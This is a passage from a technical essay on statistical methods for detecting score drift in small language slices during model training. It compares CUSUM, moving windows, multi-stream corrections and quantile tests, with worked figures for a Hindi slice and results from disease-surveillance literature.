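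Starting the sum above zero, called a head start, can help if drift may be present from the first step. Saccucci and colleagues recommend starting at half the threshold, as the chemical company DuPont did in most of its more than 100,000 daily CUSUMs. For the Hindi slice, starting at 5.08 nats would halve the number of scores needed to detect an immediate rise in the bad-score rate from 1% to 5%, from about 246 to 123. By Ville's inequality, this adds at most 0.6 percentage points to the false alarm probability. The benefit disappears once normal scores bring the sum back to zero.

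A change that begins between two bad scores is harder to see in the gaps than one that begins right after a bad score. Bourke shows that the average length of the gap containing the change is the sum of the old and new average gaps. For a rise from 1% to 5%, that is about 120 scores, so the first bad score after the change tends to follow a gap that looks ordinary for the old rate. In his tables, a chart with an average of 100 events between false alarms detects a doubled rate after 12.6 events if the change comes at a random moment, and after 10.7 if it comes right after an event.

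The gap version saves work when people update a chart by hand. A training program logs every score anyway, so the Bernoulli version is simpler to run. Scores from the same step have no meaningful order, so it makes sense to add up their evidence before checking the threshold or resetting the sum. For example, a prompt with 2 bad and 14 good answers adds 2 × 1.61 − 14 × 0.041, or 2.6 nats.

### When counting beats averaging

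Reducing a score to yes or no loses information. With a cut-off of 0.23, scores of 0.05 and 0.20 count the same. Whether counting still works better than a test on the average score depends on how the drop in scores is spread across the answers.

Suppose the scores of 2% of Hindi answers drop by three standard deviations, or 0.60 points, and the other 98% stay the same. The average falls by only 0.06 standard deviations, and a CUSUM on the average gains 0.0018 nats per score. If we instead count scores below the old 1% quantile, three quarters of the lowered scores fall below that cut-off, which raises the share of bad scores from 1% to 2.48%. A CUSUM on this count gains 0.0078 nats per score, more than four times as much.

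If every answer's score drops by half a standard deviation instead, the average provides 0.125 nats of evidence per score. The share of scores below the old 1% quantile rises to 3.4%, but counting those scores provides only 0.018 nats per score. The table shows both changes, assuming normally distributed scores and the threshold of 10.15 nats.

| What the test tracks | 2% of answers drop by 3 standard deviations | All answers drop by 0.5 standard deviations |
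|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.0018 nats, 5,600 scores | 0.125 nats, 81 scores |
| Share below the old 5% quantile | 0.0028 nats, 3,600 scores | 0.044 nats, 230 scores |
| Share below the old 1% quantile | 0.0078 nats, 1,300 scores | 0.018 nats, 570 scores |

For the concentrated damage, even the best of these tests needs slightly more than the 1,280 scores in the run. The chart with a threshold of 4.9 nats would need about 620, because a rise to 2.48% is almost exactly what it is designed to detect. The test on the average would still need more scores than the run has, even if its threshold were lowered in the same way.

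The 5% quantile performs much worse here because ordinary low scores hide the damaged ones. A lower cut-off does better. Counting scores more than three standard deviations below the average would gain 0.014 nats per score, because only one normal score in 740 falls that low. But the run would normally produce fewer than two such Hindi scores, so the engineer would need thousands of earlier scores to estimate the normal rate.

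The full scores contain at least as much information as any count of them. Using all of that information requires a likelihood ratio that matches how the damage changes the score distribution, which the engineer rarely knows in advance. Running one CUSUM on the average score and another on the count of scores below a low cut-off covers both columns of the table. Splitting the 5% false alarm probability evenly between them raises each threshold by only 0.69 nats.

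### What health surveillance learned about rare events

Health agencies face the same shortage of events when they watch for increases in birth defects. In 1978, Chen proposed the sets method, which counts the births between successive cases of a malformation and raises an alarm when several gaps in a row are shorter than a fixed limit. *On surveillance methods for congenital malformations* (1986) presented an optimised version and found it more efficient than a CUSUM in some conditions.

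Sego, Woodall and Reynolds (2008), in *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates*, found that the Bernoulli CUSUM did better than the sets method and two modifications of it in all but a very few of many cases. They chose each method's settings by a minimax criterion, which guards against the worst case. They measured the average wait for an alarm after the method had been running for some time, so that a favourable starting value could not decide the result.

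Earlier comparisons had mostly used the Poisson CUSUM, which adds up cases over a period such as a month before each update. According to Woodall, grouping births is less efficient than updating after each one, so the sets method had been compared with a weaker CUSUM. One modification of the sets method had also benefited from a hidden head start. *Applications of Control Charts in Medicine and Epidemiology*, a dissertation that includes the same comparison, likewise attributes earlier misleading conclusions to unrealistic or overlooked assumptions.

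The sets method is weaker because it discards part of the evidence. Suppose four successive gaps between bad scores are 3, 4, 2 and 60, and the limit is 40. The last gap exceeds the limit, so the sets method starts again. A CUSUM for a rise from 1% to 5% gains 4.6 nats from the first three gaps and loses only 0.8 from the fourth.

In *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) calculated how many patients different hospital control charts need to detect a rise in a bad outcome. They adjusted the charts to have similar false alarm rates, about one per 14,400 patients when the bad outcome occurs at its normal rate of 1%. The p-chart plots the share of bad outcomes in each block of 200 patients, and the EWMA chart plots a moving average that gives recent patients more weight.

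| Rise in the rate of bad outcomes | CUSUM | EWMA chart | p-chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 750 patients | 990 patients | 1,000 patients |
| 1% to 3% | 320 patients | 350 patients | 600 patients |

A fourth chart, which plots each gap between bad outcomes separately, could not detect these rises because no gap was short enough to cross its lower limit. The gaps are informative only when a test accumulates them. The dissertation *Univariate and Multivariate Surveillance Methods for Detecting Increases in Incidence Rates* found that the Bernoulli CUSUM also tends to beat the scan statistic, which counts bad outcomes in a moving window.

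### Why normal approximations fail for small counts

Many control charts treat a count as if it followed a normal distribution and raise an alarm when it is more than three standard deviations above its average. If the distribution were normal, this would happen by chance about once in 740 periods. But with blocks of 30 patients and a usual rate of 1%, two bad outcomes in one block are enough to raise an alarm, and Neuburger and colleagues give the false alarm rate as one every 28 blocks, or 840 patients.

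Applying the same rule to each Hindi prompt would cause a similar problem. With 5% of scores below the cut-off, 16 independent answers contain 0.8 bad ones on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so four bad answers cross the limit. This happens by chance once in about 143 prompts. Over 80 prompts, the probability of at least one false alarm is 43%, compared with 10% if the counts were normally distributed. A limit based on exact binomial probabilities would require five bad answers, which reduces the probability of a false alarm over the 80 prompts to about 7%.

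A common rule of thumb is to use the normal approximation only when at least five bad scores are expected per period. For the Hindi slice, that takes 100 scores (about 39 steps) if 5% are normally bad, and 500 scores (about 195 steps) if 1% are. A Bernoulli CUSUM doesn't need the approximation because it uses the exact probability of each yes-or-no outcome.

Transforming the counts to make them more normally distributed doesn't solve the problem either. In *Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts*, Rogerson and Yamada simulated one such transformation, aiming for an average of 500 periods between false alarms. When the expected count was below two per period, the actual average was almost always much lower, and at some expected counts around 0.15 it was below 100. The Hindi slice averages 0.128 bad scores per step at the 5% cut-off.

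The results were also erratic, with 212 periods between false alarms at an expected count of 0.96 and 635 at 0.98. Counts can only be whole numbers, so a tiny change in the expected count can determine whether one more case crosses the threshold.

Rogerson and Yamada instead used a Poisson CUSUM, with thresholds calculated for the small counts themselves, to monitor respiratory infections in 287 Boston census tracts. One tract, which normally had 0.12 cases a day, triggered an alarm after four cases in six days, partly because its cumulative sum had risen slowly over the preceding months.

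### Setting the cut-off and the normal rate

The calculations so far assume the normal share of bad scores is known. In practice the engineer has to estimate it, and a low rate is hard to estimate from few scores. In *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026) simulated charts whose thresholds came from an estimated rate. In every setting they examined, 40% to 60% of the charts gave false alarms more often than planned.

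To fix this, they calculate the threshold from an upper confidence limit for the normal rate instead of the estimate. They tested this on records of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among travellers returning from 86 countries. The correction reduced the number of alarms from 26 to ten and the number of false alarms from 12 to one, but the corrected charts missed five of the 14 outbreaks that the uncorrected charts had found.

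For the Hindi slice, the size of the correction depends on how many scores the engineer collects from the starting model. If 10 of 200 scores are bad, the estimate is 5% but the 95% upper limit is about 8.5%. A threshold that allows for a normal rate of 8.5% leaves little room to detect a rise to 10%. If 100 of 2,000 are bad, the upper limit falls to 5.9%. Collecting 2,000 scores would take 125 prompts with 16 answers each, and add less than 2% to the 128,000 rollouts in the run. (Correlated answers would widen both limits.)

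Choosing the cut-off from the same small sample causes a similar error. Suppose the engineer takes the fifth-lowest of 100 starting scores as the cut-off and assumes a normal rate of 5%. The true share of normal scores below it could easily be anywhere from 2% to 9%. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 5% to 10% climbs on average whenever more than 7.2% of scores are bad. About one in seven cut-offs chosen this way will have more than 7.2% of normal scores below it, and the CUSUM then climbs towards a false alarm without any drift.

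Choosing the cut-off after looking at the run is worse. An engineer who tries ten cut-offs and keeps the one with the most striking rise has had ten chances of a false alarm, which can raise the probability of one from 5% to as much as 50%. Fixing all ten in advance and averaging their evidence keeps that probability at 5%, but the average can be up to 2.3 nats lower than the evidence from the best cut-off. If the share of scores below the cut-off rises from 5% to 10%, making up 2.3 nats takes about 110 more scores. Recalculating the cut-off at each step as the 5% quantile of the latest scores makes the test useless, because about 5% of them then fall below it however bad they get.

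Counting bad scores misses some declines even when the cut-off is well chosen. If the Hindi cut-off is 0.37 and an answer's score falls from 0.90 to 0.40, the answer still counts as good. Counting also can't detect further drops in scores already below the cut-off, however long the run. Detecting those drops requires a test of how far scores fall below the cut-off.

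## Pooling over training steps and over slices

Any test on the Hindi slice has to combine scores from many steps. The engineer can run a CUSUM, or can average the scores over a chosen stretch of steps, called a pooling window, and compare that average with the starting level. The length of the window determines which drops the test can find.

### Fixed blocks

Suppose the engineer cuts the 500 steps into 50 blocks of ten and tests each block once, at its end. A block holds about 25.6 Hindi scores, so if the scores are independent, their average has a standard error (typical random error) of about 0.2 standard deviations. To keep the false alarm probability for the run at 5%, each test can have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, which puts the alarm line 3.09 standard errors below the normal average. For 80% power, the true average must be another 0.84 standard errors lower, a total drop of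 3.93 standard errors, or 0.78 standard deviations.

| Steps per block | Blocks | Hindi scores per block | Alarm line (standard errors) | Drop found with 80% power (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 25.6 | 3.09 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 10 | 128 | 2.58 | 0.30 |
| 250 | 2 | 640 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

Making the block 25 times as long lets us detect a drop one-seventh as large. The extra scores reduce the smallest detectable drop by a factor of five, and running fewer tests reduces it by a further factor of 1.4.

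The 0.11 in the last row is smaller than the 0.21 that CUSUM needs for a drop halfway through the run, but it applies only to a drop that begins exactly where a block begins, and the alarm comes 250 steps later. A drop that starts in the middle of a block affects only half of the block's scores, so the block's average moves half as far. If scores fall by 0.30 standard deviations 25 steps into a 50-step block, the chance of an alarm is 19% at the end of that block and 80% at the end of the next. The engineer will probably learn of the drop 75 steps after it began. If scores fall at step 375 and the blocks are 250 steps long, there is no next block, and the drop must be 0.22 for 80% power.

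Long blocks also average away a brief change. Suppose scores fall by 0.78 standard deviations for ten steps and then recover. A ten-step block that lines up with the fall detects it 80% of the time, a 50-step block 21% of the time and a 250-step block 12% of the time. If the fall is split equally between two ten-step blocks, the chance that at least one of them raises the alarm is only about 25%.

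Romano, Eckley and Fearnhead (2024), in *A Log-Linear Non-Parametric Online Changepoint Detection Algorithm based on Functional Pruning*, describe the same dilemma for batches and moving windows. Small ones miss small changes, and large ones delay the detection of big changes. Short blocks are even less attractive for a rare slice, because a fifth of the ten-step blocks would contain no Hindi prompt.

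### Moving windows and weighted averages

A moving window covers the most recent steps, for example the last 50, and the engineer recalculates its average after every step. The window contains only changed scores 50 steps after a lasting drop begins, wherever that is. The alarm line has to be stricter because there are now 451 overlapping tests instead of ten separate ones. The tests share most of their data, so the line moves only from 2.58 to about 3.2 standard errors, and the drop that the window finds with 80% power grows from 0.30 to about 0.36 standard deviations. For a fixed block to contain only changed scores within 50 steps of any starting point, the blocks could be only 25 steps long, and the drop would have to be 0.46 standard deviations to be found with the same power.

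An exponentially weighted average gives each new score a weight λ and multiplies all older weights by 1 − λ. It is as steady as a plain average of (2 − λ)/λ scores, so λ = 0.0155 corresponds to 128 Hindi scores, or 50 steps. A score's weight halves after about 17 steps, and 50 steps after a drop the average has moved 86% of the way to the new level. The weighted average doesn't jump when an odd prompt leaves the record, as a moving window does. But λ still fixes how quickly old scores lose weight, and the engineer has to pick it without knowing how large the drop will be.

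### Searching over window lengths

The scan statistic counts bad scores in a moving window. For example, if 1% of Hindi scores are normally bad, an alarm that sounds at six bad scores among the latest 100 has about a 3% chance of sounding falsely during the run. Epidemiologists first used such scans on complete historical records to look for past clusters of disease. Joner, Woodall and Reynolds (2007), in *Detecting a rate increase using a Bernoulli scan statistic*, calculated how many observations the scan needs when it runs on incoming data. They too found that the Bernoulli CUSUM tends to detect lasting increases sooner, but they consider the scan reasonable where simplicity matters, because the loss of efficiency is fairly small.

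A window fixes the duration of a change and leaves its size open. CUSUM has an advantage because it fixes the size instead, so the duration can vary. *Poisson-FOCuS* (2022), which presents a method for finding gamma-ray bursts in photon counts, proves that for any window length, a CUSUM set for a suitable size detects every burst that the window detects. It may also detect bursts that only windows of other lengths would catch.

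A test can search over many window lengths at once to cover changes of every size. The table shows how much harder this makes detection in the Hindi slice when the 5% false alarm probability is divided equally among all the windows. A window whose average is z standard errors low gives z²/2 nats of evidence. The last three columns give the approximate number of changed scores before the alarm, and a dash means the average evidence never reaches the threshold.

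| Test | Threshold (nats) | Drop of 1 | Drop of 0.5 | Drop of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One window length, 128 scores | 7.7 | 44 | 89 | – |
| Eleven lengths, from 1 to 1,024 scores, each double the last | 9.9 | 25 | 101 | 403 |
| Every length, 819,840 windows in all | 14.0 | 28 | 112 | 448 |
| CUSUM set for a drop of 0.5 | 10.15 | 27 | 81 | – |

Searching eleven window lengths instead of one raises the threshold by 2.2 nats but lets the test find a drop that the single window would miss. Searching every length raises the threshold by another 4.1 nats with no benefit here, because neighbouring windows are nearly the same. Simulated thresholds would be lower, with the largest reduction for the search over every length. Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, proves that searching a thinned-out set of lengths loses nothing to first order in his setting. His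 set contains every length up to some limit, followed by lengths that increase by a constant factor.

A full search takes little computing time in a training run. After n scores there are n possible starting points to check, so each new score takes more work than the last, but 1,280 scores need only about 820,000 comparisons in total. For faster data, where this growth matters, Romano and Fearnhead's earlier algorithm, FOCuS, discards starting points that can never again give the strongest evidence, whatever the size of the change. According to Romano and colleagues, about 20 remain on average after a million observations. *Gamma-ray burst detection with Poisson-FOCuS and other trigger algorithms* (2023) adapts the method for computers on board the HERMES Pathfinder satellites. An engineer who logs a few scores per step can run the full search, and its threshold deserves more attention than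 its computing time.

### Why sixteen answers are not sixteen samples

The calculations so far ignore the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two such answers, which is also the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between prompts. The average of m such scores has the variance

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. Statisticians call the bracket the design effect. It is 1 if the answers are unrelated and m if they always get identical scores, in which case 16 answers count as one. Dividing the number of scores by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

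With m = 16 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5, so the 1,280 Hindi rollouts are equivalent to about 233 independent ones. Standard errors and the smallest detectable shifts both grow by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3. The smallest detectable drops for the three block lengths rise from 0.78, 0.30 and 0.11 standard deviations to 1.8, 0.71 and 0.26. Ten-step blocks would therefore only just reach 80% power to detect the invented Hindi fall.

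The value 0.3 is an assumption, but it is close to a published measurement. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. An engineer can estimate ρ from the training log. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, averages of 16 independent scores would have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the prompt averages in the log have a standard deviation of 0.117, ρ is about 0.3. Yes-or-no counts need a separate estimate, because falling below a cut-off may be more or less correlated within a prompt than the scores are.

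The simplest way to fix CUSUM is to treat each prompt's average score as one observation. The run then has 80 observations, and the threshold ln(80/0.05) is only 7.4 nats. A drop of half a standard deviation gives 0.36 nats per prompt, so the expected wait is about 20 prompts, or 127 steps, compared with 32 steps in the calculation that assumed independent scores.

Generating more answers to the same prompts barely helps, because it reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the noise from sampling prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates these two kinds of noise. If scores for answers to the same prompt have a correlation ρ of 0.3, 16 answers to one prompt are equivalent to 2.9 independent ones, and 64 are equivalent to 3.2. The equivalent number never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

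Having a judge model grade the same answer again helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 among repeated ratings of one item on VerifyBench, a benchmark for checking answers. Ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Even 80 prompts may carry less information than 80 independent observations if many of them are similar. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups the prompts of common benchmarks by meaning and finds fewer independent groups than prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for related questions. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that among the methods it compared on clustered questions, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right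 coverage at every sample size. A normal approximation is also unreliable for short blocks. A ten-step block has 1.6 Hindi prompts on average, so its figure of 1.8 standard deviations is optimistic.

Correlation also makes a clean record weaker evidence of a low harm rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no harmful outputs should shift the odds towards a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1%. A tenfold shift takes 458 approximately independent trials. If 1,280 clean Hindi rollouts were independent, they would shift the odds more than 600-fold. If correlation makes them equivalent to only 233 independent trials, the shift is about threefold.

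Comparing each prompt with itself removes much of the variation between prompts. Suppose the starting model has already answered the same 80 prompts 16 times each, and the engineer subtracts its average score on each prompt from the later model's average on that prompt. If the prompts' relative difficulty hasn't changed, the differences between them cancel, and the 80 prompts give as much information as about 910 independent scores, instead of 233. In practice, training makes some prompts easier relative to others, which brings back part of the variation.

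### Separate alarms for a hundred slices

Hindi is unlikely to be the only slice of interest. If the prompts divide into 100 slices, each as small as the Hindi one, and each has an independent test with a 5% false alarm probability, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. The standard Bonferroni correction lowers each test's false alarm probability to 0.05%. This adds ln(100), or 4.6 nats, to the threshold of 10.15 and so requires about 45% more samples. For a drop of half a standard deviation, the expected wait rises from 81 to 118 independent scores. With ρ = 0.3, it rises from 20 to 33 whole prompts, or from 127 to 206 steps.

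A less strict aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the slices flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg method does this by lowering the threshold when many slices look bad together. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) applies it to e-detectors, one per data stream. With K streams, the method finds the largest r for which at least r streams have e-detectors of K/(αr) or more, then flags the r streams with the most evidence. Here α is the permitted error per step, which is 0.05/500 in the running example. A slice flagged alone then needs 13.8 nats of evidence, but if 30 are flagged together, each needs only 10.4.

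The simulation ran 100 streams for 400 steps, with one observation per stream at each step. In some runs, 10 or 50 of the streams shifted by half a standard deviation at step 101. The delays below are the average number of observations until a rule flagged 80% of the changed streams at once.

| Rule | Chance of any alarm if nothing changes | Delay, 10 changed | Delay, 50 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
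| Separate alarms, uncorrected | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Separate alarms, Bonferroni | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| False discovery rate control | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |

False discovery rate control identifies the changed streams sooner, and the advantage grows as more streams change. It hardly speeds up the first alarm, which came after 29 observations instead of 30 when 50 streams changed. It is therefore more useful to an engineer who wants a list of damaged languages than to one who will pause the run at the first alarm.

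The false discovery rate is hard to limit when the engineer chooses when to look. If nothing has changed and the engineer waits for the first alarm, every detection reported then is false, however long the alarm took. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that this happens with any rule that has a finite average run length. An older rule by Gandy and Lau kept the rate near 5% at any step fixed in advance, but it raised a false alarm by step 400 in 91% of runs without a change. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore limit the error divided by the expected monitoring time. For a run of known length, this gives an ordinary limit of 5% at whatever step the engineer stops.

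### Adding up evidence across slices

All these rules need strong evidence from a slice before flagging it. If we only need to know whether something has gone wrong somewhere, we can combine weak evidence from many slices to raise an alarm. Whether combining evidence is faster depends on how many slices have changed.

The table compares two ways to test the average scores of 100 independent slices once, at the end of the run. The first looks only at the slice with the lowest average relative to its normal level, and the second adds up the deviations of all 100. The table shows how far each changed slice must fall, in standard errors of its own average, for the test to have 80% power with a 5% false alarm probability.

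| Slices changed out of 100 | Test on the lowest slice | Test on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 25 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.25 |

The sum does badly when only one slice changes because the other 99 add only noise. It catches up when around 11 slices change, close to the theoretical dividing line of 10, the square root of the number of slices.

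That theory concerns the detection boundary, the smallest drop that any test can find when only a few of many slices have changed. Suppose N^(1 − β) of N slices have changed, with β between 1/2 and 1. As N grows, each changed slice must have dropped by at least √(2r ln N) standard errors, where r is β − 1/2 for β up to 3/4 and (1 − √(1 − β))² above that. For 100 slices, the formula gives 3.0 standard errors if one slice has changed, 1.2 if five have, and zero if ten have. These values are too low for as few as 100 slices, because the formula leaves out terms that vanish only when N is very large, but the required drop does shrink as the number of changed slices rises from one to five.

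Some tests can approach the boundary even when the number of changed slices is unknown. Among 100 unchanged slices, an average of about 2.3 will be at least two standard errors low by chance. Seven would be suspicious, even if no single one is low enough for an alarm, because seven or more occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Higher criticism makes this comparison at every level, not just at two standard errors, and keeps the most surprising excess. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, prove that it reaches the boundary for a broad class of distributions, not only normal ones.

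For tests that run continuously, Chan finds three cases for a large number of streams, N, depending on how many of them change. If the number of changed streams is below the logarithm of the average run length, their evidence adds up, and the delay is roughly that of a single stream divided by the number of changed streams. Above that threshold, the delay follows a version of the detection boundary and grows with ln N. Detection is almost immediate once the number of changed streams exceeds the square root of the product of N and that logarithm. With 100 slices and an average run length of 10,000 steps, the two thresholds are about 9 and 30 changed slices.

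His test converts each stream's evidence into a score that rises very slowly at first. A stream four standard errors from normal adds about 270 times as much to the total as one that is one standard error away, while squaring the deviations would make the ratio only 16. This keeps the noise of unchanged streams out of the sum. In his simulation, each of 100 streams gives one observation per step, the changed ones shift by one standard deviation, and every test has an average run length of about 5,000 steps. These are the average delays in steps.

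| Streams changed out of 100 | Largest single stream | Sum of CUSUMs | Chan's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

The test on the largest stream performs best only when a single stream changes, and even then its advantage is small. Later work refines how to weight weak evidence. *Likelihood Scores for Sparse Signal and Change-Point Detection* (2021) argues that no single cut-off for ignoring weak streams is likely to suit every number of changed streams, so it discounts weak streams gradually. *Optimal Sequential Detection by Sparsity Likelihood* (2023) uses such scores in a test that runs continuously and attains the lower bounds on detection delay.

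A slice in the running example gets far less information per step than a stream in this simulation, so for a drop of half a standard deviation with ρ = 0.3, delays would be roughly 8.6 times as long. The test on the largest stream would need about 220 steps to detect a drop in one slice, close to the 206 calculated above. If ten slices dropped together, that test would need about 108 steps, the sum of CUSUMs about 83, and Chan's score about 55.

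Dandapanthula and Ramdas also compared tests that only raise a general alarm with tests that name the changed streams. When 25 of 50 streams shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, the sum of CUSUMs took 8 observations on average to detect the change, and separate CUSUMs with a common threshold took 27. When 5 streams shifted, the sum took 37 and the separate CUSUMs took 44. Chan's score took 9 observations with 25 streams shifted and 44 with 5. Chan's score also raised an alarm before the change in about 9% of runs, compared with about 3% for the sum of CUSUMs, although their average run lengths were similar.

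Estimating how far each slice has dropped, instead of assuming a size, requires much more evidence when there are many slices. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives a lower bound in which K unknown shifts add (K/2) × ln ln γ nats to the evidence needed in the worst case, where γ is the average run length. For 100 slices and an average run length of 10,000 steps, this adds about 111 nats to the usual 9.2.

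A window-limited CUSUM needs less computation because it estimates the shifts from only the latest observations, then uses those estimates in the ordinary running sum. One version uses James–Stein estimates, which pull all the estimated shifts towards zero. In a comparison on 100 streams, with windows of 30 to 80 observations, this version did best when the change was spread over most streams. Tests that discount weak streams, including Chan's, did best when one stream changed.

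A sum of CUSUMs has an advantage over the batch average even when scores fall in many slices. Each CUSUM cannot go below zero, so a slice that improves cannot cancel one that gets worse. In the invented scores, the English gain hid the Hindi drop in the batch average, but it would add nothing to a sum of CUSUMs set to detect drops.

The slices share one model and often one judge, however, so their scores may rise and fall together even without lasting drift. The Bonferroni correction remains valid under such dependence as long as each slice's own test does, but a threshold for a sum does not if the engineer derived it for independent slices. If the averages of 100 slices have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, their sum has about 6 times the variance it would have under independence (a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.05), so chance swings are about 2.4 times as large. For the same problem in disease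 counts from neighbouring regions, *Univariate and Multivariate Surveillance Methods for Detecting Increases in Incidence Rates* recommends a weighted moving average of all the counts that takes their correlation into account. For a training run, the engineer could estimate the correlation between slices from steps before any suspected drift, but with 0.16 prompts per slice and step, that estimate needs a long record too.

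## Testing a score quantile instead of the mean

A counting test needs a cut-off score, but an engineer using a new judge model may not know which score marks a disastrous answer. Tracking a quantile avoids having to choose a cut-off. The engineer picks a share of the answers, such as the worst 1% or 5% of Hindi answers, and checks whether the highest score in that group has fallen.

### A quantile test is a counting test

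Suppose 1% of Hindi scores normally lie below c, so c is the 1% quantile. The quantile later falls below c exactly when more than 1% of scores lie below c, at least if no two scores are tied. If 3% of scores lie below c, for example, the lowest 1% are all among them, so the quantile is lower than c. Conversely, if the quantile is lower than c, the scores below c include the 1% below the quantile and some more between the quantile and c.

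Howard and Ramdas (2021), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, build their method on this equivalence. If c is the quantile for a share p, each new score falls below c with probability p, like a biased coin landing heads. An engineer who knows c can therefore test the quantile with the Bernoulli CUSUM described earlier.

The cut-off c usually has to come from a baseline sample, and setting it too high causes false alarms. The safe choice is a baseline score that probably lies at or below the true quantile. Among 200 independent baseline scores, an average of 10 fall below the true 5% quantile, and four or fewer do so only 2.6% of the time. The fifth-lowest score is above the true quantile only in those cases, so it is a safe cut-off with more than 95% confidence. With 2,000 scores, the 84th-lowest is safe at the same confidence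 level.

This caution makes the test slower. The table shows how long a counting test typically takes to detect a drop of half a standard deviation in all Hindi scores, when scores are normally distributed and the threshold is 10.15 nats.

| Baseline scores | Cut-off | Scores needed after the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Lowest | Far more than the run has |
| 200 | 5th-lowest | About 2,300 |
| 2,000 | 84th-lowest | About 360 |
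| Quantile known exactly | 0.37 | About 230 |

With 200 baseline scores, only about 2.5% of normal scores lie below the safe cut-off. The drop raises that share to 7.2%, which is hard to distinguish from the permitted 5%. An unlucky baseline can still give a cut-off that is too high, which adds at most 5 percentage points to the false alarm probability.

### The fewest samples that can bound a quantile

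The lowest score in a sample is the most conservative lower bound the sample can give for the 1% quantile. Even this bound is too high if all n scores lie above the quantile, which happens with probability 0.99 to the power n. That probability drops below 5% only when n reaches 299. With fewer independent scores, no method that works for every distribution can give a 95% lower bound on the 1% quantile, apart from the bottom of the scale. For the 5% quantile, the minimum is 59 scores.

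The Hindi slice takes about 23 steps to collect 59 scores and about 117 steps to collect 299. If the 16 answers to a prompt always did well or badly together, the test would need 59 or 299 prompts instead of scores. Collecting 59 Hindi prompts takes about 369 steps, and the run has only 80, so it could not reach 299.

An upper bound on the 1% quantile needs far fewer scores than a lower bound. With 16 independent scores, the second-lowest lies above the 1% quantile with a probability of 98.9%. If that score is below the known normal level of the quantile, the engineer has evidence that the quantile has fallen. A few very low scores can therefore justify an alarm early in the run, but 95% confidence that the quantile is still above some level takes at least 299 scores. If the engineer doesn't know the normal level, the alarm also needs a lower bound on the quantile of the baseline scores.

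### How much information a quantile gives up

The mean uses the value of every score, while a quantile test uses only which side of the cut-off each score falls on. To compare the two, let f(q) be the probability density of scores at the quantile q. The observed share of scores below q varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Moving the cut-off by a small amount h changes this share by about f(q) × h, so an error e in the share becomes an error of e/f(q) in the score. The variance of the sample quantile is therefore about

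p(1 − p) / (n × f(q)²).

The variance of the sample mean is σ²/n. If every score falls by the same amount, the mean and the quantile also fall by that amount, so the efficiency of the quantile relative to the mean is

f(q)² × σ² / (p(1 − p)).

For normally distributed scores, testing the 5% quantile is about 22% as efficient as testing the mean, so it takes about 4.5 times as many samples to detect a small uniform shift. Testing the 1% quantile is about 7% as efficient and takes about 14 times as many samples. Testing the median is more efficient, at 64%, because scores are densest there.

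The quantile's efficiency is higher for larger shifts, because the share of scores below the old cut-off grows more than proportionally with the shift. For a drop of half a standard deviation, the efficiencies are 35% and 14%, consistent with the earlier waits of 230 and 570 scores for counts and 81 for the average.

A quantile test needs fewer samples than a test on the mean if drift moves the quantile much further than the mean. The two tests need equal numbers of samples when the 5% quantile falls about 2.1 times as far as the mean, or the 1% quantile 3.7 times as far. If the spread of Hindi scores grows by a fifth and the mean stays the same, the 5% quantile falls by 0.33 standard deviations and the 1% quantile by 0.47. A test on the mean cannot detect this change, however long the run. Counting tests would need about 930 scores at the 5% quantile and 1,100 at the 1% quantile, so the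 run is long enough only if the change comes early.

How well the quantile test works also depends on the shape of the distribution of normal scores. If they were spread evenly between two limits, the 5% quantile would be 1.75 times as efficient as the mean, even for a shift that moves every score equally. If most scores cluster near 0.8, a few disastrous ones cluster near 0.1, and the quantile falls between the clusters, the density there is almost zero and the sample quantile jumps from one cluster to the other. *A likelihood ratio approach to sequential change point detection* (2018) includes a sequential test for a change in one quantile and excludes this case by requiring a positive density at the quantile. It also restricts the tails of the distribution to control the error of quantile estimates in small samples.

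### Coarse scores and ties

Many judge models give whole-number grades from 1 to 10, so thousands of scores are tied. Suppose 0.4% of answers normally get a 1 or a 2, and another 1.1% get a 3. The 1% quantile is then 3, because 0.4% of grades are below 3 and 1.5% are at or below it. If the share of 1s and 2s more than doubles to 0.99%, the quantile is still 3. If that share reaches 1.01%, the quantile drops to 2.

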